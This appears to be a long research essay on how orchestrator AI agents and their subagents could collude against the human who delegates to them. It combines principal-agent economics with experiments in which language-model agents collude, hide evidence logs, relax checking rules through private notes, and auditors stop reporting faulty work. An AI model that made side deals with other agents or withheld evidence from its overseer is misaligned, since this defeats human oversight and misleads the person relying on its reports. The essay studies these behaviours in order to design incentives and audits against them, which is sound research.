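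The human has to observe both what the job cost and what the result was worth. If the human sees only the cost, the orchestrator can raise its income by delivering cheap, poor work. If the human sees only the quality, the orchestrator has no reason to reveal overspending. The share may also be expensive. At *k* = 0.8, the human gives away 80 percent of all savings, including those a subagent would have revealed anyway by openly reporting an easy task.

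Rewards for correct outcomes can also discourage checking, as they did in Shi and colleagues' game. Luo and colleagues show why a penalty for accepting bad work is an unreliable remedy. Let a checker without the log gain 1 point for a correct verdict and lose 1 for a wrong one, plus an extra penalty λ for accepting bad work. If the work is correct with probability *p*, the expected points are

accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)

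reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*

Accepting earns a higher reward unless λ is at least (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*). When 87 percent of the work is correct, λ must exceed about 11, and at 95 percent it must exceed 36. The penalty needed to keep a checker careful therefore grows as the other agent becomes more reliable, and the trainer has to know how reliable that agent is to set it.

Luo and colleagues avoid this problem in PROVE, their training method, by scoring each verdict mainly on the evidence behind it.

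| What the checker received | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better for any value of *p*. A checker can't do well by rejecting everything either, since a correct verdict based on the log earns more. The trainer only needs to know whether the log arrived. A program checks this by splitting the log into 50-character pieces and testing whether at least 99 percent of them appear in the messages.

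The method also gives each message, private note and verdict its own score. A private note receives the score of the agent's next verdict, so training discourages notes that lead the agent to relax the rule. The steps an agent takes on its own task are scored by whether it got the task right. When Luo and colleagues left out this task score, the agents became worse at their tasks.

They trained Qwen3.6-27B on fewer than 200 interactions of six episodes each. On new task sequences of ten episodes, joint acceptance without the log fell from 65 percent of episodes to 1 percent, with no detectable change in task success. When the log could be sent, acceptances based on it rose from 40.5 to 50.5 percent of verdicts, so the model hadn't simply learned to reject everything. It also kept rejecting when its partner was an untrained copy that accepted without evidence.

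Training made the agents less likely to act on the points and feedback, which were the same as before. After a note relaxed the rule, the untrained model followed the note in its next verdict 72 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the trained model. A human who can train the models may therefore not have to offer a larger reward than every incentive the models meet later.

These agents had no supervisor, but a trainer could adapt the method to an orchestrator by planting logs in practice tasks and rewarding reports that include them, whether or not the final answer is right. A trainer who plants the logs knows which ones exist, but the orchestrator might learn to disclose only the kind that trainers plant.

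### Penalties and deposits

A reward depends on what the orchestrator shows the human. A penalty depends on the human discovering what it left out. If the human discovers a hidden log with probability *q* and then imposes a penalty *F*, the penalty alone deters the side deal when

*q* · *F* ≥ *k* · *D*

With *k* · *D* at 80 credits and a 10 percent chance of discovery, *F* must be at least 800.

The human also has to distinguish an orchestrator that hid the log from one that never found it. In the running example, an honest orchestrator finds no proof for 40 percent of easy tasks. Penalizing every empty report on a task that later turns out to have been easy would therefore penalize honest orchestrators too. A trace showing that the log was in the orchestrator's context would establish that the orchestrator hid it.

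An orchestrator with limited liability can't pay 800 credits that it doesn't have. The human can instead require a deposit before the job and keep it if the orchestrator is caught cheating. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous agents, sizes these deposits by how likely each type of check is to catch a given form of cheating. It estimates the chance of catching a correctly formatted result with a subtly changed meaning at about zero if software only compares digital fingerprints, 33 to 67 percent if several agents repeat the work, and 70 to 90 percent if a human reviews it. To deter a gain of 80 credits, the deposit would have to be 160 at a 50 percent chance and 100 at an 80 percent chance, and no deposit would be enough if the check never caught the change.

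Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested deposits on AI agents meant to control robots in *Breaking the Secret*. In their simulation, ten agents choose tasks worth 100 each, and two to five of them can collude by keeping tasks from the others or physically blocking their way. Every agent first pays an honesty deposit. A colluder who reports the group before it does any damage receives the other colluders' deposits. The reporter must also put up a second deposit, which it loses if the system's manager rejects the report.

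Without an honesty deposit, all the agents colluded. Collusion fell to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro at a deposit of 1,000 with the least random model settings, while DeepSeek-V3.2 needed a deposit of 2,000. The deposit needed to prevent collusion thus depends on the model, so a human can't calculate it from the money at stake alone.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the scheme one at a time. Without a reward for reporting, collusion by the ChatGPT model at a deposit of 500 rose from 53 to 67 percent. When the scheme no longer hid who had reported, DeepSeek's collusion at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63 to 85 percent. Hiding the reporter is harder in vertical side deals. A reporter can hide in a group of five, but an orchestrator with only one subagent in the deal would know at once who had reported it.

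The second deposit is meant to deter false accusations. With deposits of 1,000, an agent that falsely accuses four others gains 4,000 if the manager believes it and loses 1,000 if not, so lying is profitable on average if the manager would believe it more than 20 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues rely on the manager to watch whether the accused agents do what the accuser predicted. That would be harder if the agents were accused of leaving something out of a report, since there may be no later behavior to watch.

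Liu and colleagues assume that the manager is honest, so no supervisor in their study could join the collusion. In the runs that measured how many tasks the system completed, they fixed the number of whistleblowers in advance. Those runs show how well the system works after someone reports, so the evidence that deposits change the models' choices comes from the collusion rates.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared enforced penalties with a written ban on collusion in simulated markets. Pairs of language models ran competing firms and decided how much of several goods to produce. The firms could collude by dividing the goods between them, so that each faced less competition. In one condition, the prompt banned collusion. In another, the firms could read a public list of rules and sanctions, and software applied the sanctions when the market results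 showed signs of coordination.

Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without rules and 5.6 percent with enforcement, with 90 runs per condition. The written ban did not reliably reduce it. This suggests that a line in the prompt telling the orchestrator and its subagents not to collude would do little. However, the firms had no supervisor, and the software could enforce the rules because it had the market results. If enforcement software relies on an orchestrator's report, the orchestrator can withhold the information it needs.

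Both studies told the agents about the sanctions in advance. This may explain why the sanctions worked better than Cahyono's penalties, which came without explanation and after the habit had formed.

### An auditor that needs something to catch

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closer to the supervisor's problem in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, because they train one model to do the work and another to check it. They start from the economics of crime. In 1968 Gary Becker modelled offenders as weighing their gain against the chance and severity of punishment. He and George Stigler later proposed paying law enforcers enough to make collusion unattractive.

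In the game, a solver gives either an honest answer or a persuasive wrong one, and an auditor decides whether to audit it. The solver receives *r*(A) if the auditor finds the answer honest or doesn't audit, and a lower reward, *r*(M), if an audit exposes a wrong answer. The solver also gains Ω for any wrong answer, which represents the tendency of ordinary training to reward persuasive answers. The auditor gains *r*(catch) for exposing a wrong answer, loses *r*(fp) for challenging an honest one, and loses *r*(audit) for every audit.

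Let *a* be the probability that the solver is honest and *b* the probability that the auditor audits. The solver does better by being honest when

*b* · (*r*(A) − *r*(M)) > Ω

and the auditor does better by auditing when

(1 − *a*) · *r*(catch) − *a* · *r*(fp) > *r*(audit)

If the solver is always honest, audits only cost the auditor money, so it stops auditing. The solver then gains by giving wrong answers, which makes auditing worthwhile again. As long as Ω is positive but smaller than the solver's loss from exposure, the only equilibrium is one in which both act at random and neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone:

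*a* = (*r*(catch) − *r*(audit)) / (*r*(catch) + *r*(fp))

*b* = Ω / (*r*(A) − *r*(M))

Suppose the auditor gains 3 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses 1 for a false alarm, while the solver gains 2 from a wrong answer and loses 4 if exposed. The solver is then honest half the time, and the auditor audits half the time. If the trainer doubles the solver's loss to 8, the auditor audits only a quarter of the time, but the solver is still honest only half the time. Fewer audits are now enough to deter the solver, but the auditor's rewards still determine how often the solver must be wrong for an audit to be worthwhile. To make the solver more honest, the trainer has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising the reward for a catch to 5 makes the solver honest two thirds of the time.

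Economists call this the paradox of penalties, and people's behavior only partly fits it. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, as predicted, but offenders also responded to it more than the equilibrium predicts.

Learning models may never settle at this equilibrium, because they can keep cycling around it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. They first assign a value to each outcome for the human:

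| Outcome | Value to the human |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, no challenge | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, auditor catches it | 0.5 |
| Solver declines to answer | 0.1 |
| Correct answer, auditor challenges it | −0.3 |
| Wrong answer, nobody notices | −1.0 |

A controller then chooses among eight sets of rewards for the two models. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a set, trains the solver for 75 steps and then the auditor for 75, and measures the average value to the human on separate problems. It keeps a running average for each set that gives recent rounds more weight. To choose the next set, it draws a random number around each average, with a wider spread for sets tried less recently, and picks the set with the highest number. This method, called Thompson sampling, keeps the controller trying sets whose value is uncertain.

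The solver and the auditor both used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model. The solver wrote a program or declined. The auditor either stayed silent or wrote one test that a faulty program should fail. The table gives wrong programs as a percentage of all samples on 200 problems kept out of training.

| Training | Wrong programs (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9 |
| Solver alone, rewarded for correct programs | 62.2 |
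| Both models, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8 |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8 |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6 |

The last figure is 52 percent below the best of the fixed alternatives. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, another programming test, the share of wrong programs was 56.8 percent, compared with 84 percent for the version trained on rewards of 0 or 1. Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems than the 0-or-1 version, and by the human's table of values it did worse than the untrained model. But it mostly declined problems it would have failed. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, 99 percent of its programs failed.

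The controller's choices may not have produced the gain. By the end it had used each of the eight sets between 8 and 11 times, and its estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Switching between rewards may have helped regardless of which set came next. The main comparisons don't include a controller that switches at random, and each method had only one training run.

Under the default rewards, the auditor stayed silent 99.7 percent of the time partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues explain this by the theory, which predicts that an auditor has less to gain as the solver improves. But nearly 60 percent of the programs sampled on the separate problems were still wrong, so the auditor had many left to catch. The reward values suggest another cause. The auditor lost 2 points for an unusable test and earned only 1 for a catch, while silence about a faulty program carried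 no penalty. An orchestrator might similarly stop reporting problems if it were penalized more for a badly formatted report than for failing to report.

### When the solver and the auditor act as a pair

In this experiment, the auditor acts as the supervisor and the trainer as the human. But the equilibrium is based only on what each model could gain by changing its behaviour on its own. Agarwal and colleagues mention that the models might collude, but their game includes no way for the models to make a side deal.

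As an illustration, suppose that they can make one and that the solver can transfer value to the auditor without loss. The solver has written a wrong answer that an audit would certainly expose. With the figures used above, the auditor would gain 3 − 1 = 2 from an audit and the solver would lose 4. The solver can offer the auditor 3 not to audit, which leaves both better off by 1. To remove the gain from this deal, the rewards must satisfy

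*r*(catch) − *r*(audit) ≥ *r*(A) − *r*(M)

A catch reward of 5 is just enough, because the auditor then gains 4 from an audit and the solver can't offer more than that. Heavier penalties are now more harmful than in the original game, because the solver would offer more to avoid an audit. Doubling the solver's loss to 8 would raise the necessary catch reward to 9. If only a fraction *k* of a transfer reaches the auditor, the auditor's gain from an audit only has to match *k* times the solver's loss.

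The condition assumes the solver has already answered wrongly. If the solver and auditor can make their deal beforehand, they can also agree to produce wrong answers on purpose. The next table shows their combined payoff compared with an honest answer that nobody audits. The last column adds a penalty for wrong answers that the auditor doesn't report but someone discovers later.

| Outcome | Catch reward 3 | Catch reward 5 | Catch reward 2.5 and an expected penalty of 3 |
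|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, no audit | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, auditor catches it | 0 | +2 | −0.5 |

A catch reward of 5 stops the pair from gaining by hiding a wrong answer, but they still earn 2 more from a wrong answer than from an honest one. With a catch reward of 6, they would earn 3 more by staging errors for the auditor to catch, much as Tirole's workshop could profit from extra faults. No catch reward solves this, because a wrong answer that nobody audits is always worth Ω more to the pair. The penalty in the last column solves it and also allows a smaller catch reward.

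One of the eight reward sets in the experiment includes such a penalty. When the solver writes a faulty program and the auditor doesn't report it, the solver loses 0.55 points and the auditor loses 0.35. The trainer can apply these penalties because it runs the benchmark's tests on every program. A person who delegates research has no such tests and would need some other check that neither model controls.

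## Whether the orchestrator should set the subagents' rewards

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the trainer set the rewards of both models. A human could instead reward only the orchestrator and let it reward the subagents from its own reward, much as a homeowner pays a builder who then pays the electrician. This saves the human effort, and the orchestrator usually knows more than the human about each subagent's task. But the orchestrator keeps whatever it doesn't pass on. Tirole thought it made no difference who pays the agent when secret payments are possible. Later economists found that it can matter, depending on what the supervisor knows, whether the supervisor can bear a loss, and what happens to an agent that turns down the supervisor's offer.

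### What the orchestrator keeps for itself

Suppose a job costs a subagent either 10 or 20 credits, with equal odds, and only the subagent knows which. If the human offers the subagent 20 credits directly, it always does the job.

Now suppose the human pays the orchestrator a price *P* once the job is done, and the orchestrator makes the subagent a single offer. An offer of 20 always succeeds and leaves the orchestrator *P* − 20. An offer of 10 leaves it *P* − 10 but succeeds only half the time. The orchestrator therefore offers 20 only if

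*P* − 20 ≥ 0.5 · (*P* − 10)

which means that *P* must be at least 30. If the low cost has a probability of 0.8, a low offer is a better gamble, and the human has to pay 60 before the orchestrator will always offer 20. In general, if the low cost has probability *p*, the price is 20 + 10*p*/(1 − *p*).

The human may decide not to pay this much for the job. With equal odds and a job worth 40 credits, the human gains 20 credits by paying the subagent directly but only 10 by paying the orchestrator 30. Paying the orchestrator 10 instead raises the human's average gain to 15, but leaves half the jobs undone.

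These numbers are invented, but the effect is well known. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, traces it to a chain of buyers who each have power over the next seller and each hold back some of the price. R. Preston McAfee and John McMillan (1995) studied an intermediary who knows no more about the agent's cost than the principal does. According to Mookherjee, they found that delegation is costly because the intermediary has limited liability. Without limited liability, the human could charge the orchestrator in advance for the 10 credits it always earns at a price of 30, and so pay only 20 overall.

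### A supervisor with only a hint

In the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, the agent produces output at a cost per unit that is either low or high. The supervisor and the agent both see a signal about which cost is more likely, but the principal sees neither the signal nor the cost. The signal is soft information, so the supervisor can report whatever it likes.

Under centralized rewards, the principal offers contracts to both parties. If they accept, the supervisor makes the agent a take-it-or-leave-it side offer of a private payment and a plan for what the two will report. An agent that refuses the side offer can still work under the principal's contract. The model assumes that both parties keep to any side deal they make.

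Suppose the agent's cost is equally likely to be 10 or 20 credits a unit, and the signal is right two thirds of the time. After the agent has produced *q* units, further output is worth 60 − 5*q* credits a unit to the human. The efficient output is then 10 units for a low-cost agent and 8 for a high-cost one.

A cheap agent can pretend to be expensive and earn a rent of 10 credits on every unit that the human orders from expensive agents. To limit this rent, the human orders fewer than 8 units from expensive agents, and should order fewer still when the agent is more likely to be cheap. The best order is 4 units after a signal of "probably cheap", 6 with no signal, and 7 after "probably expensive", which gives a cheap agent a rent of 40, 60 or 70 credits respectively.

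If the supervisor and the agent couldn't collude, the human could learn the signal without paying for it by asking both and penalizing any disagreement. The human would then gain 172.5 credits on average, compared with 170 without a supervisor. But when the agent is cheap and the signal indicates this, the supervisor and agent can both report "probably expensive". This raises the agent's rent from 40 to 70, so the collusion stake is 30.

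To prevent this, when the supervisor reports "probably cheap", the human can pay it 30 credits if the agent turns out to be cheap and charge it 60 if the agent turns out to be expensive. The supervisor breaks even on average because, after this signal, the agent is twice as likely to be cheap as expensive.

The charge creates a new temptation, since the supervisor can avoid paying by reporting "probably expensive" whenever the agent is expensive. However, the supervisor's uncertainty about the agent's cost protects the human, because the supervisor has to make its side offer before it knows that cost. If the offer lets an expensive agent produce 7 units instead of 4, a cheap agent can claim to be expensive too, and the supervisor has to leave it a rent of 70 instead of 40. The supervisor would save 60 credits when the agent is expensive, which happens one time in three, and lose 30 when the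 agent is cheap, so on average it gains nothing.

### Why delegation can do as well

Now suppose the human deals only with the supervisor and offers it a price for each of three quantities. The supervisor must deliver one of these quantities and is responsible for paying the agent.

| Units delivered | Payment to the supervisor |
|---|---|
| 10 | 170 |
| 7 | 140 |
| 4 | 20 |

After a signal of "probably cheap", the supervisor can order 10 units from a cheap agent and 4 from an expensive one. It pays the cheap agent 140 credits, 100 for the cost and 40 of rent, and keeps 30. It pays the expensive agent 80 and loses 60. These gains and losses are the same as before and again average zero. After "probably expensive", it orders 10 or 7 units and passes on everything it receives. The supervisor is sometimes indifferent between two orders, but a tiny change in the prices would settle its choice.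 The human again gains 172.5 credits on average.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues prove that, throughout their model, the principal can do as well by delegating as under the best centralized contract that withstands collusion. They call this result the Equivalence Principle.

When the principal contracts with both parties, it can decide what the agent would earn by refusing the side offer, but this doesn't help it here. If a cheap agent could earn a rent of 70 by refusing, the supervisor would have to leave it 70 under any side deal. Letting an expensive agent produce 7 units would then cost the supervisor nothing extra, and the deal would be easier to make. The principal therefore wants the agent to earn as little as possible by refusing, and under delegation an agent that refuses already gets nothing.

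Delegation can even have an advantage over centralized contracts, under which the supervisor may change its beliefs about an agent that refuses a side offer. This can lead to outcomes that are bad for the principal. Delegation rules out those outcomes, as long as the principal can commit to not communicating with the agent.

### Knowing nothing and knowing everything

A signal that is right only half the time is useless. Supervision is also worthless in this model when the supervisor knows the agent's cost exactly. Such a supervisor can pay a cheap agent only its cost, without worrying that it will imitate an expensive one. It can then report "probably expensive" about every expensive agent and never pay the charge. The supervisor and the agent act like one party that knows its own cost, so the human faces the same problem as without a supervisor. In the example, the human's gain falls back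 to 170 credits, whereas an honest supervisor with the same knowledge would have raised it to 205.

The first example has a similar result. An orchestrator that knew the subagent's cost would offer exactly that cost, 10 or 20, so the human could always get the job done for 20. The human would save the 10-credit markup but would still pay as much as without an orchestrator. The orchestrator would only gain the rent that a low-cost subagent would otherwise keep.

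A more accurate signal also requires larger penalties. If the signal were right 90 percent of the time, the human would have to pay the supervisor about 78 credits for a correct report of "probably cheap" and charge it 700 for a wrong one. A risk-averse supervisor would want a lot of compensation for taking that risk. The human can reduce the risk by ordering more similar quantities after the two signals, but then makes less use of the signal. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that with a risk-averse supervisor, the human does best when the signal is moderately accurate. A risk-neutral supervisor that could pay any charge would stay useful at any signal accuracy below 100 percent.

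A supervisor with limited liability couldn't pay even the charge of 60. The equivalence depends on that charge, so it doesn't contradict the loss McAfee and McMillan found.

### When direct rewards do better

In *Mechanism Design with Collusive Supervision*, Celik (2009) models a supervisor with a different kind of knowledge, who can rule out some of the agent's possible costs with certainty. For example, the agent's cost might be 10, 15 or 20, and the supervisor might learn either that it is 20 or that it is one of the two lower values. Under a standard condition on how costs are distributed, Celik finds that the principal does worse by delegating to this supervisor than by having no supervisor. If the principal contracts with both the supervisor and the agent, it does better than with no supervisor, even though the two collude.

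Mookherjee explains that a supervisor put in charge buys too little from the agent to keep more of the rent. If the agent can refuse and work under the principal's own contract, the supervisor has to offer the agent more and gains less by buying too little. In this setting, the principal benefits from giving the agent that fallback. *Collusion and delegation under information control* (2020) points out that the agent has two possible costs in the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues and three in Celik's. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues leave open whether their equivalence extends beyond two. Subagents' tasks come in many degrees of difficulty, so a human shouldn't rely on that equivalence.

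In 1998, Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström studied hidden effort instead of hidden costs. In their model, as Mookherjee describes it, two agents work on a project that either succeeds or fails, and one agent can see how hard the other works. Neither agent's pay can be negative. Because the agents can collude, the principal gains nothing by asking one about the other's effort and does best to pay each a fixed amount if the project succeeds. In many cases, the principal can also pay everything to one agent and let that agent pay the other, at no extra cost.

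Suppose a subagent's effort costs it 6 credits and raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9. A promise of 10 credits for success is just enough to get the subagent to make the effort, because 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the orchestrator receives *W* for success and pays the subagent out of it, it expects to gain 0.9(*W* − 10) by promising the 10 credits and 0.3*W* by promising nothing, so it makes the promise only if *W* is at least 15. If the orchestrator needs at least 5 credits for its own part of the work, letting it set the subagent's reward costs the human nothing extra. If it needs only 2, the human has to promise 15 credits instead of the 12 that would be enough if the human set both rewards.

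Direct rewards have another advantage when side deals are hard to enforce. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues assume that the supervisor and the agent can enforce a secret side deal as reliably as an official subcontract, and they note that direct rewards do better otherwise. An orchestrator and a subagent that meet once and remember nothing will often be unable to enforce a side deal that reliably. If the human lets the orchestrator set the subagent's reward, the arrangement between them becomes official and therefore enforceable. Direct rewards also do better when many supervisors are honest, because the principal can then tolerate an occasional side deal. And if the agent can bargain over its subcontract, delegation leaves the principal worse off, whereas a principal that contracts with both parties can undo the effects of the agent's bargaining power.

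### Limiting what the orchestrator may offer

So far the orchestrator could offer the subagent anything. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) study a principal that limits those offers in advance. The principal publishes a list of allowed menus, such as sets of prices and quantities. An intermediary, called the delegate, has private information and chooses one of these menus. The agent then picks an item from it or declines.

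They show that the principal can achieve an outcome through the delegate exactly when two conditions hold. The delegate must be willing to take part and reveal what it knows, given what it expects of the agent. The agent must be willing to do the same even after learning the delegate's private information, because the delegate's choice of menu can reveal it. If the principal dealt with both directly, it could withhold that information from the agent, so the agent would need to be willing only on average over what the delegate might know. Any loss from delegating comes from the stricter requirement that delegation places on the agent.

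In one of their cases, the right restrictions remove the whole loss. A seller reaches consumers through an intermediary who could also keep the product. Without restrictions, the intermediary charges consumers too much, and one that values the product little may not buy it at all. The seller can fix both problems by tying the resale price to the wholesale price and promising to buy back unsold goods. Suppose the intermediary and the consumer each value the product at between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely. An intermediary that values it at 80 then agrees to resell at 80, pays 60.5, and gains 19.5 whether or not the consumer buys. One that values it below 50 can buy it for 50 and return it for 50 if the consumer doesn't buy it. The seller earns as much as it would in the best possible auction between the intermediary and the consumer.

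Their procurement case is closer to an orchestrator that uses compute too freely. An organization lets a division buy from suppliers, but the division values the purchases more than the organization does. Under their assumptions, the best rule caps the division's expected spending and lets it make any offers it likes within that cap. If suppliers with higher costs are more common, a maximum price for each quantity works equally well. These rules limit the overspending but don't eliminate it. In a third case, two partners own an asset and want it to go to whoever values it more. A mediator can arrange this if their shares are similar enough, but no restriction on one partner's offers to the other can.

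Thereze and Vaidya assume that the principal can observe and regulate the contract between the delegate and the agent, which rules out secret payments. They leave collusion between the delegate and the agent as an open question.

The first example shows how much depends on that assumption. The human can restore the result of direct payment by requiring the orchestrator to pass on 20 credits for the job. But suppose the orchestrator secretly demands 10 of them back in exchange for assigning the job. A cheap subagent agrees and an expensive one refuses. The orchestrator gains 5 credits on average, and the job gets done only half the time. To stop this, the human has to add a margin *m*, payable when the job is done, that satisfies

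*m* ≥ 0.5 · (*m* + 10)

The margin must be at least 10, so the human pays 30 again and the rule saves nothing. If only a fraction *k* of the returned credits reaches the orchestrator, the required margin falls to 10*k*.

Even if the human rewarded the subagent directly, the orchestrator could make the same demand as long as it still decided who got the job. Direct rewards protect a subagent only if it can refuse the side deal and still do the work for the reward the human offers. *Collusion and delegation under information control* identifies this fallback as the main difference between centralized and delegated contracts. A human who rewards subagents directly but lets the orchestrator assign the work therefore loses much of the benefit of centralized rewards.

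### What carries over to orchestrators and subagents

None of these models is about AI, and none of the experiments described so far tests them on language models, so what follows is inference.

An orchestrator that reads a subagent's full context sees the same files, searches and dead ends as the subagent, so it may have little doubt about how hard the task was. In the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, when the supervisor has no such doubt, it still makes no difference whether the human or the supervisor sets the subagent's rewards, but only because the human is as badly off either way as with no supervisor.

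An orchestrator that shares the subagent's weights might also be better able to predict how hard the subagent would find a job, though it still wouldn't know what is in a file that only the subagent has opened. A subagent trained to defer to its orchestrator could remove the uncertainty more simply by truthfully saying how hard the job is when asked, without the extra payment, or rent, that a low-cost agent requires in the economic model.

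An orchestrator that receives only a short summary, as in Claude's Research feature, is left with more doubt about the subagents' work. The human could try to preserve this doubt by withholding information, but the orchestrator needs information to judge the work. The argument for withholding it also applies only to soft information, which the human can't verify. An orchestrator that reads everything is more likely to find hard evidence that a task was easy, so rewarding it for such evidence seems better than hiding the subagents' work from it.

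The other obstacle is that a deployed orchestrator usually can't be penalized. In training, its score can go below zero, so a trainer could deduct the 60 that the equivalence requires. But a trainer can often also score the subagents directly, as Wu and colleagues did, and then has less reason to let the orchestrator set their rewards.

The best argument for delegation is that a human can't take in reports from hundreds of subagents. Mookherjee describes his 1992 work with Nahum Melumad and Stefan Reichelstein on agents who can't tell the principal everything they know. They found that delegating to an agent who also does part of the work was strictly better than some common forms of centralized control, under three conditions. The principal must agree terms with this agent before the agent talks to its subcontractor, the agent must be risk-neutral and able to bear losses, and the principal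 must be able to see either how the two divide the work or what the subcontractor receives. The result also assumes that the agent and subcontractor don't collude. Mookherjee warns that the agent could claim to have passed on more work than it did and share the resulting subsidy with the subcontractor.

A human who delegates rewards should therefore set the rules before the orchestrator contacts any subagent. The human should set a reward for each kind of result and a cap on total spending before the orchestrator learns how hard the job is. The human should also set a minimum budget that the orchestrator must pass on for each kind of task, so that it can't gain by underfunding a subagent and hoping it succeeds anyway. Software should record the budgets, scores and assignments that the subagents receive, because the human can't otherwise verify the orchestrator's account of them. The human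 should also decide how subagents get their assignments, since an orchestrator that can withhold work can demand a favour for granting it.

Subagents could do the orchestrator a favour that no budget record would show, such as praising its plan, so the human should also ignore their praise when rewarding the orchestrator.

### Contracts that AI principals learn to set

A human could have an AI system learn these prices instead of calculating them by hand. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting et al., 2024) presents an early version. At each step of a task, an AI principal offers the agent a payment for each possible outcome. The agent sees the offer and chooses an action, but the principal sees only the outcome. Payments can't be negative, so the agent has limited liability.

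In one of their examples, an action that costs the agent 0.8 has a 90 percent chance of producing the outcome the principal wants, and a free action has a 10 percent chance. For a single step on its own, a payment of 1 for that outcome is just enough to motivate the costly action, because the agent expects 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 from it and also 0.1 from the free one.

In each round of training, the agent learns its best response to the current payments, and the principal then adjusts the payments to that response. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if both know the rules of a task with *T* steps, this process reaches an equilibrium in at most *T* + 1 rounds. For larger tasks, they used neural networks to estimate the value of each choice.

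The method was tested on the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains five times as much from a coin of its own colour as from one of the other's, so the two do best together if each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal aimed to get them to do this while paying them as little as possible. The learned payments came close to an equilibrium. A simpler, hand-written payment rule with the same total subsidy produced much less combined reward.

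The framework has no supervisor, and only the principal pays the agents, so it can't represent a side deal. Ivanov and colleagues contrast it with earlier work by Christoffersen and colleagues, in which one agent proposes how to redistribute rewards and the others can accept or veto it. This allows transfers between agents, but they are part of an open contract.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) applies contracts to an agent that secretly chooses which language model to use and how much text to let it process. The principal sees only the quality of the result and gives the agent a share of its value. The agent uses a cheap model when its share is below some threshold and may switch to a better one when the share is above it.

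It isn't always worthwhile for the principal to pay the agent enough to use the better model. Suppose that, in the paper's formulas, the cheap model can reach a quality of at most 60 and the better one 90, and that the agent needs a share of at least 4 percent to run the cheap model and 10 percent to run the better one. The best share for the principal to offer for the cheap model is then 20 percent, which gives a quality of 48 and leaves the principal with 38.4. To make the agent switch, the principal has to offer just over 50 percent. Quality rises to 72, but the principal keeps only about 36.

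Sreenivas and Larson fitted their formulas to six pairs of openly available models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. They then let a simulated principal and agent learn by trial and error, and both ended up close to the predicted choices. An orchestrator that picks a model for each subagent faces a similar decision. But their study has only two parties, and the chosen model has no interests of its own, so the study can't show whether the orchestrator and a subagent would make a side deal.

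*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) suggests paying AI agents for performance. Providers now usually charge by the amount of text processed or by subscription. The paper's basic model also has one principal and one agent, and it rules out negative payments. If researchers added an orchestrator to such a model and let it pay the subagent, the markup from the first example would appear. An AI principal that paid only the orchestrator would have to learn to offer 30 credits for a job it could have bought directly for 20.

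## Independent checks, subagent reports and secret rewards

If the orchestrator is the only one reporting on the subagents, it can withhold information however the human divides up the rewards. The human can add a second source, such as another supervisor or the subagents themselves. The human can also hide the size of the orchestrator's reward from the subagent, so the subagent doesn't know how much to offer for silence. Economists worked out these designs for people, and several of the designs depend on the fact that people can't be copied or reset.

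### An auditor from outside

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study shareholders who have a manager audited. The shareholders can use internal auditors, who are free but may collude with the manager, or pay for external auditors, who never collude. Auditors are useful if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. But the shareholders shouldn't threaten the harshest possible punishment, because a manager facing a heavier one will offer a larger bribe.

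The running example shows when an outside auditor is worth its cost. The orchestrator finds proof of an easy task in 30 percent of jobs. With *k* at 0.8, a reward of 80 credits keeps it honest, which costs the human 24 credits per job on average. Suppose the human also sends an outside auditor to a share γ of the jobs for which the orchestrator reports no proof. The auditor always finds a hidden log, and an orchestrator that hid it loses *F*. If the subagent repays only when the log stays hidden, the reward needed to prevent a deal falls to

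*r* = 80(1 − γ) − γ*F*

If *F* is 80, auditing half of the jobs that come without proof reduces the reward to zero. These jobs make up 70 percent of the total, so the human audits 35 percent of all jobs, which is cheaper than paying rewards if an audit costs less than about 69 credits. If the orchestrator has nothing to lose, the human has to audit every job without proof to avoid paying the reward, which is worthwhile only if an audit costs at most 34 credits.

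When the agents are honest, there is less reason to keep auditing them, as in the game between solver and auditor. Having software choose which jobs to audit at random would make it easier to keep the audits going.

Kofman and Lawarree assume that external auditors are honest. In an AI system, the closest equivalent is a program that compares the log with the report, because it has no interests. Using a language model from another company doesn't guarantee an honest auditor.

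### A second supervisor who could also collude

A later paper, *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), assumes that every available supervisor might collude. One of its examples is the US tax service, which is not allowed to show tax returns to outsiders. A company with confidential files may similarly have to use a second copy of the same model to check its orchestrator.

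In their simplest design, two supervisors with hard evidence examine the same subagent and report at the same time. If their reports differ, the principal rewards the truthful supervisor and punishes the other. If the subagent has a stake of 100 and can transfer all of it, it can offer each supervisor at most 50. The table shows what a supervisor gains when the reward and the punishment are both 60.

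| | Other supervisor tells the truth | Other supervisor lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0 | 60 |
| Lies for a bribe of 50 | −10 | 50 |

Telling the truth is better in both columns, so both supervisors do it. The human then never pays the reward, only the cost of running the second supervisor. A single supervisor would have needed a reward of 100.

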